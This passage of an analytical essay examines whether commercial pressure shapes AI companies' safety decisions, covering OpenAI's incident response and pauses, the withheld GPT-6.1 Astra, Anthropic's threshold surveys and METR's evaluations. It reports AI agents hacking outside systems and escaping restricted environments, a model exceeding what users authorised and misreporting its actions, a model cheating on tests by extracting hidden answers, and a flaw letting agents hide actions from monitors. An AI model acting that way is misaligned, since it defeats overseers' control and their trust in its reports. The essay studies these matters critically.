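OpenAI's silence about motive isn't evidence for or against any of these explanations. Outside lawyers helped with the company's response, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the same week it published its findings. A company in that position has good reason not to speculate publicly about why its staff made a mistake, whatever the reason was. OpenAI also says it is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response to the early warnings.

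OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in the blog post than in the technical report. The report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure, since the first might apply to almost any accident. Neither document identifies the signals or says what a good responder would have done on 27 June with only the information available that day.

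### Two alerts from the same kind of test

Comparing the alerts of 27 June and 19 July might reveal the effect of pressure. Responders traced both to the same hacking exercise, ExploitGym, but they let it continue after the first alert and began shutting it down after the second. They made the second decision before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the public scandal can't have caused the difference.

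By 19 July, though, OpenAI knew that an intruder had taken control of one of its internal services two weeks earlier, and the new alert concerned the same service. The agents also got much further into the company's systems that day than they had in June. These facts would make most people more cautious, with or without pressure. Different people may also have been on call. The comparison does show that OpenAI could stop the tests quickly once its staff thought the danger was real.

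On 27 June, as far as the record shows, a test continued unless someone decided that it had to stop. OpenAI has since changed this for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Suppose that five out of 100 severe alerts are real, and that responders can settle 60% of real and false alerts alike within half an hour. That leaves 40 unsettled alerts, two of them real. If the company continues work by default, it will carry on through both real dangers. If it pauses by default, it will catch both but also interrupt 38 harmless runs. The new rule of pausing by default is therefore worthwhile if carrying on through a real danger is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. That seems plausible for a break-in at another company, but staff may start to resent the rule if 19 out of 20 such pauses are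 unnecessary.

An incident on 20 September gave an early indication of how OpenAI would respond under the new arrangements. During a training run, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In May and June, by contrast, agents had misused the internet for weeks. But if this was one of the most severe alerts, the rule called for a pause about two hours sooner. The alert may have belonged to a lower category, or the responders may have spent the time working out what had happened. Mint doesn't give a reason for the delay, so its report isn't evidence that OpenAI was reluctant to interrupt expensive training.

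### Pausing after the danger was public

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and says it restarted that run on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

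OpenAI gave two reasons for the delay: the incident and early evidence about its next model, Astra. On 7 August, the company had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking abilities at the Critical level. Staff who wanted to slow down could therefore point to a commitment the company had made before it knew what the delay would cost. OpenAI says the cost was great but gives no figure.

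These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to lose time once a danger was serious and public, but they show much less about how it treats an ambiguous warning that nobody outside the company has heard about. By August, customers, investors and officials were all watching, so carrying on as before would also have hurt OpenAI commercially. Pressure may therefore have favoured caution for a while.

The September incident led to a broader pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them with software tools. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after the company fixed the flaws.

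In July, OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that an intruder controlled an internal service. In September it took 11 days and attacked its own defences first, although the incident that prompted the pause was much smaller. The change could reflect lessons from July or fear of the headlines from another escape. The flaws OpenAI discovered suggest that the extra time was useful whatever the motive, but they don't show that 11 days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

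OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had also admitted that its models hacked real systems during tests, and it paused some of its own testing and training that summer. But *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so that alone can't explain why one publicly embraced a pause and the other defended carrying on. Their models and incidents were different, and either company could have been right about its own. Anthropic's statement also depended on staff following the safeguards, and it is easier to promise this than to check it when staff are busy.

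### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a warning can outweigh commercial interests. The model had caused no known accident, the launch was only weeks away, and the decision seems to have been fairly close. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests, it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

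The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A company could easily have presented the model's persistence as an improvement and its overstepping as a side effect to fix later. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and confirmed the cancellation at an awkward time, the eve of its annual developer conference.

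However, the safer choice may not have been much less profitable. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it was giving up an upgrade, not its only advanced model. Customers might also have been unhappy with an agent that exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. After a summer of break-ins, another incident could have cost the company far more than a missed launch. The decision was therefore less of a sacrifice than it first appears, though this doesn't show that Jain's stated reasons were insincere.

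The press accounts don't give the model's scores or the level it needed to reach, so it is also hard to judge how close the result was. If OpenAI had set the standard in advance and GPT-6.1 fell just short, it was impressive that the company didn't explain away a borderline result. But the decision was easy if the model failed badly, and "didn't quite" understated the failure. Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

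In 2026, as before the GPT-4o launch in 2025, people at OpenAI had doubts about a model's behaviour shortly before a launch. The testers in 2025 could say only that something felt off, and the company launched. In 2026 the doubts came from tests of specific behaviour, including deception, which OpenAI had promised after GPT-4o to treat as grounds for blocking a launch. That promise may explain why OpenAI decided differently in 2026, or companies may take a warning more seriously when it comes from a test designed to find the problem. But the models were also far more powerful by then and the company was under much closer scrutiny, and two decisions aren't enough to show which change made the difference.

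## How AI companies decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Companies also have to decide whether a new model's abilities put it over a capability threshold. Anthropic used to rely heavily on rule-out tests for this. These tests are easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that fails one almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability.

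A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose one model in five has the ability, and 98% of those models pass the test. If only 10% of the other models pass, a failure cuts the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to about 0.6%. But as models improve, more of those without the ability pass too. When 90% of them do, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to 21%, and few models fail.

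When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its capability thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. The model's system card reports that Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for this threshold. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take a person about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 sped up the code 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. On a set of research tasks it scored 0.612, just over the rule-out line of 0.6. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much from the tests and said it would probably stop using them.

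A company can reasonably drop a test that nearly every model passes, but it then has to choose other evidence when it already has a model to launch.

Anthropic also says its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic didn't think the model had interfered with the tests, because the company had found no sign that it had dangerous goals. But it warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This is direct evidence of schedule pressure during a threshold assessment, though it doesn't show that the pressure changed the conclusion.

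### Eleven hours or 270

Harder tests could replace the ones that models now pass, but the results can be difficult to score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways.

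| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and the last is nearly seven working weeks.

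There is a case for each way of scoring tasks on which a model cheats. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, but it might have solved some of those eight tasks honestly if it had tried. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the eight tasks gives 50%, but discards two-fifths of the data. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks.

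METR had no product to launch, so the 24-fold difference between its lowest and highest figures comes from the difficulty of the measurement. A company with a product to launch could report only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully say that it had used METR's standard method. METR published all three figures and said that none was robust.

It still had to reach a conclusion, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which gave it no reason to expect a big jump. Reasoning from the trend is sensible for most models, but it would fail for the first model to break the trend, which is the model a threshold is most needed to catch.

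### A survey of sixteen staff

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

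Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic used the survey again in a report on the risks from its models, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined it. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. METR said it would be more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

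Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, which is asymmetric scrutiny whatever the motive. Five respondents had said the model could do the job, and the follow-up could only lower that number. If a fifth of all respondents had misread the question, about two of the eleven reassuring answers would also have been mistakes. Anthropic could have checked the reassuring answers too by sending eleven more messages.

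Anthropic had a specific reason to ask again, because several of the five respondents had given answers that seemed to conflict. For example, some said the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. METR, which saw only summaries, had no reason to think the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone. Outsiders know about the original five answers because Anthropic published them.

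The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and staff were told at the start that their answers would be one of the main grounds for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.

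METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have chosen "Unlikely". The result would have been 0 of 16, even though a 40% chance is too high to count as ruled out. METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

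METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed without such outside evidence. Anthropic's verdict was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it didn't exist when Anthropic launched the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought that Anthropic could release the model but that its system for deciding "has broken down".

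By July 2026, Anthropic was relying mainly on its staff's daily experience with its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the most important evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their own work and it did not seem close to replacing them. Daily use may reveal a model's weaknesses better than any test. But this evidence is even harder to check than the survey, because there is no fixed question or count of answers. Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its research, but publishes only some of those figures, for competitive reasons.

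### Who has to prove what

A company can add safeguards only after it has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless it has shown that the model isn't. Under the second rule, often phrased as "cannot rule out", a company that is uncertain adds safeguards, and the burden of proof is on those who want to launch with fewer.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards whenever the chance is above 10% would add them to this model, while a company that waits until the chance is above 90% would not, even if both agree about the evidence. The 10% rule makes sense when failing to add needed safeguards is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, and the 90% rule makes sense only when the reverse is true.

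Anthropic used a "cannot rule out" rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security and blocks on dangerous requests, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

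Anthropic described its approach to Opus 4.6 as similarly cautious. It said it was in a "gray zone" where it was difficult to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for automated research. It concluded that the model had not crossed it, but still took the main additional step that crossing would have required, which was to report on the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The other requirement, ASL-3 security, was already in place, so Anthropic had little to gain from concluding that the model was below the threshold. But a survey that can only show that a probability is below 50% is weak evidence for ruling something out, and this weakness would have mattered much more if Anthropic had relied on the survey to avoid an expensive safeguard.

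OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows both stages of such a rule. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it said that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI therefore acted before it had proof, and it gave the model its most serious label just before a launch, when commercial pressure would favour a milder one.

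OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after the Critical label, but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. A Critical finding halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the label probably disrupted the company's plans less after it tightened its controls in August than it would have in July. The pressure may then have shifted to the judgement of whether the safeguards were good enough.

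A "cannot rule out" rule also leaves the company to decide how low the chance of danger must be to count as ruled out. If one executive sets that limit at 10% and another at 1%, they can follow the same written rule and reach opposite verdicts on a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

### Judging whether a model could help make weapons

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

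Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is roughly whether a model can substitute for human expertise in developing such weapons. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic believed its Mythos 5 model could not, but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make them. These judgements are consistent, because a model can help novices a great deal without replacing a leading scientist. But it is hard to say how much help would amount to replacing one, and Anthropic's definition of CB-2 gives no numerical line.

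Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. One test was to design RNA sequences, a task that 57 people from the leading edge of the field had also attempted. Opus 5's average result beat those of at least three-quarters of them but did not beat the best. Anthropic describes this test as a necessary but insufficient early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, so a strong score again could not settle whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

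Anthropic turned to a small trial of more realistic work, giving each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings. One produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cited this as evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model and had not reached CB-2.

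The trial was closer to what CB-2 describes than a two-hour exercise is, so Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously. But it consisted of only two attempts, and a model that succeeds half the time has a one in four chance of failing both. Anthropic had also decided not to run trials with human participants on Opus 5, on the grounds that it was no more capable than Mythos 5, and this trial was part of its case for that. We can't tell from a single case whether Anthropic would have given as much weight to two attempts that made Opus 5 look more dangerous than its test scores did.

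The decision about the CB-1 threshold was easier. Anthropic said it could not be fully confident whether Opus 5 had reached it, but treated the model as if it had and applied the same protections as for earlier models. According to the system card, whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the necessary safeguards are already in place, so Anthropic may discuss the question in less detail. Having the safeguards in place removes much of the reason to bias the judgement, but with less detailed discussion, the public may learn less about what the models can do.

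### Do the published reasons support the verdicts?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, thinks most of the companies' published conclusions about capability thresholds lack support. His *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* looks at models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released in 2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to being too easy to be useful. But OpenAI concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of its High threshold, without explaining why those scores fell short or what score would have led to a different conclusion.

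Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies underestimate their models because they don't try hard enough to draw out their abilities. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The Meta model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

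He also objects to reassurance based on comparing models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without the ASL-3 protections it gave Opus 4, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. Since Opus 4 might have been well over the threshold, Sonnet 4 could have been less capable and still dangerous. The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 avoids this mistake, because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, and a weaker model must be below it too. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it could be wrong about every model it clears by the same comparison.

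The companies have good reasons not to rely on test scores alone. Their thresholds describe effects in the world, such as replacing a researcher, that no short test can reproduce. Opus 4.6 passed most of its automated research tests but failed a significant number of real tasks at Anthropic that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A rule based only on those tests would have wrongly put it over the threshold. Tests can also miss abilities, and Anthropic says its biology tests may not capture how much a generally better model helps with research.

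These reasons justify using judgement, but they don't answer Stein-Perlman's request that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. A company can do that without fixing a single score. For example, Anthropic could have said before the survey how many of the 16 would have to say "likely" for it to treat the threshold as crossed. It set no such number and said only that it would expect many positive answers from most or all of its departments. Five might not have been enough by that standard, but nobody can be sure.

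Writing out the full argument helps, but it can reveal how much of it is assumption. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasoned that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

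Six reviewers from outside the company spent about four person-months examining this argument. Their account, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reports that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model or had written it only as research.

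They also challenged the claim that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to argue that an AI would need exceptional stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of one faulty software update, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. These cases show that ordinary supervision can let a very harmful change through even when nobody is hiding anything. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a person or an AI could cause such damage deliberately without being caught first.

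The reviewers praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning more clearly than most companies do, and they could find these weaknesses only because it had done so. They warned that developers who write their own safety cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives, but an undefined term or an untested assumption can just as easily be an honest mistake.

### Lenient verdicts and new rules

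A company that doesn't want a model to cross a threshold can also move the threshold. Someone applying the existing threshold may give a milder verdict than the evidence supports without noticing, but changing the threshold is deliberate. Executives can have good reasons to change it, such as new evidence about the danger.

Outsiders need to be able to see when a company changes its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs over time without clear justification. They point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it.

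Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and the Opus 4.6 system card said models would very probably be able to cross it in the near future. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in July, it asked whether a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress. To judge acceleration, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress.

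A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would cross the old threshold, and would cross the new one only if it also sped up progress enough. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones", which leaves unclear whether it would have crossed the old threshold. Changing the threshold could therefore have affected the decision even if nobody judged Opus 5 leniently.

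The change to the threshold had less effect on safeguards than it might seem. Crossing the old threshold would have required a written argument about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks from all its models, whether or not they cross the threshold. The timing could suggest that Anthropic moved a threshold its models were about to cross, but there was also a reasonable case for looking at the pace of research directly. METR argued in its review that AI could dangerously speed up progress long before it replaced every researcher.

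Another part of the rewrite had more to do with competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company's market position therefore affects what it must do about a danger, even if it judges the danger accurately.

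OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

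The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the least careful company could end up setting the standard for the others. Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten, and OpenAI's score nine when a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards score four. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to five and still be more careful than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then lower its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could collectively weaken in this way because several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

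A clause like this could make evaluators more honest, because calling a model dangerous would no longer necessarily delay its launch. But someone still has to judge whether the rival's model is as dangerous and its safeguards are weaker. Pressure can affect that judgement too, and whoever makes it has much less information, because the company can't inspect its rival's tests.

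## What staff and outside testers say about pressure

Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, made it clearer how much a safety finding could cost an AI company. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private sale. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. If a delayed launch left that rate $10 billion lower for one month, the company would lose about $830 million in sales.

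Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion. Money from the share sale can cover the gap at first, but Anthropic can pay the later bills only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

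OpenAI hopes to go public as early as 2027. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI declined to comment. If the source is right, the company used the launch of a model it had labelled Critical to attract investment.

The two companies also watch each other. On 1 September, OpenAI announced it would soon release Astra, and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models the same day. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests, and Anthropic said its safeguards would now interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Such complaints create commercial pressure to reduce false alarms.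 Anthropic may have responded by making the safeguards better at recognising harmless questions, or by letting more doubtful ones through. The 85% figure doesn't show which, because it doesn't include the dangerous requests that the safeguards missed.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders say they can't safely slow down alone, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd. These leaders know the competition firsthand, but blaming it also makes their own choices look less voluntary.

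Caution can also be good for business. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April, Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure". Staff can quote this promise when they want a delay, though it doesn't show what he would do if a delay became expensive.

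### What an evaluator's shares are worth

Anthropic's listing was expected to create thousands of millionaires on paper, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) says the new wealth across the industry would reach everyone from early researchers to administrative staff. An evaluator with 20,000 Anthropic shares would have had a holding worth $1.66 million at the offer price of $83. Its value would have fallen by about $287,000 on the first day, when the share price dropped from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close. Within days the shares were trading below $83, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

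Suppose that if she calls a result dangerous, the launch will slip and the share price will fall by 3%, costing her about $50,000. If she calls it harmless, there is a 2% chance of an accident that halves the price, an expected loss of about $17,000. She is financially better off calling it harmless. If the chance of an accident is above 6%, though, she has a financial reason to call it dangerous.

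Shares therefore encourage an evaluator to be lenient mainly about dangers that are unlikely but very harmful, because she can't lose more than her shares are worth, however many other people an accident hurts. Borderline results are often a sign of this kind of danger. The press accounts of the listing don't cover how many shares evaluators own or whether their bonuses depend on launch dates, so the size of the incentive is unknown. Even an evaluator with no shares might judge in her employer's favour, as the agents on a flat fee did in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

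### Days instead of weeks

Complaints about hurried testing at OpenAI go back to at least July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to test GPT-4o within a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team agreed that the launch had squeezed the schedule, but said a week was long enough to complete the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

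A few months later, Fortune (2024) reported that many staff had thought another OpenAI model, o1, was not ready, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had pushed to launch it anyway to strengthen the company's reputation as a leader. "Not ready" could mean unsafe or merely unfinished.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had previously taken months. The company said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and faster tests aren't necessarily worse. But the complaints extended beyond OpenAI. *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a CNBC report from May 2025 carried by NBC Los Angeles, draws on accounts from more than a dozen AI professionals, including former employees of the big developers. They described tighter timelines and a shift from research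 and safety checks towards products.

Outside testers made similar complaints in July 2026, just after the Hugging Face break-in. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company limits how much they can use it.

Under such a limit, shortening a test can make a fairly clear result borderline. Suppose testers have 60 tasks and the company allows 200 runs a day. They can run each task 40 times in twelve days, but only ten times in three days. If the model succeeds in 12 of 40 runs of a task, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 17% to 47%, so the testers can be fairly sure it succeeds less than half the time. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and they can't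 be sure of that. The shorter test leaves more room for interpretation, even if nobody has pressed the testers for a favourable reading.

Cost also limits the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If nobody pays, companies will keep using tests that their models already pass and will learn little from the results.

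Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks these problems have a common cause. AI companies choose whether to let outsiders test their unreleased models, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Pollution auditors in Gujarat needed factories' goodwill in much the same way. Having left METR, Chan has less to lose by saying this, but he did not describe a tester who had softened a finding to keep a company happy.

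### A warning about monitoring

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, gives the most direct evidence of schedule pressure. The New York Times published it the week OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further protection.

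The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw messages written before the accident, so hindsight can't have shaped the warning. The reporters may also have seen the executives' answer, or they may have relied on the employees' description of it. The article discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the newspaper isn't disinterested either.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. His published comments don't address the emails or the release dates.

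OpenAI said it left its hacking tests unmonitored because it had not ranked them among its riskiest work. If the employees are right, a deadline was also a reason for weak monitoring in at least some tests. But the article doesn't establish that their emails were about the hacking tests that led to the break-in.

It also does not show what the executives believed. They may have agreed that the monitoring was poor and accepted the risk, which they were entitled to do, or they may have judged the risk to be small because of the deadline. In either case, the emails were about how to run the tests and were sent before there was a result to interpret.

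The same article reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Stuckey's first reaction looks defensive, but nothing connects it to a launch or to money, and the company accepted the finding.

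### Resignations over culture

Several safety researchers have criticised their employers as they left. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, wrote in 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but he didn't say which actions he meant (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*).

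David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and, The Indian Express reports, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He was therefore better placed than most to know how test results became published conclusions. In an essay in the Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed.

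*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices". He did not accuse them of dishonesty, but he wanted to discuss more than particular rules. "We need to talk about culture," he wrote, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

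A week later, Robinson gave a radio interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. He compared AI companies with airports, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because someone or something else will catch the mistake. He did not mention any test result that OpenAI had judged too leniently.

His example is also about honest error. Extra checks work well against a tired mechanic's mistakes because the next person probably won't make the same ones, but they work less well against bias if everyone checking the result wants the same launch.

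OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so days earlier, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But Robinson complained that the company's ordinary work was too hurried, which can be true even if it sometimes withholds a model.

### Disagreement among those who stayed

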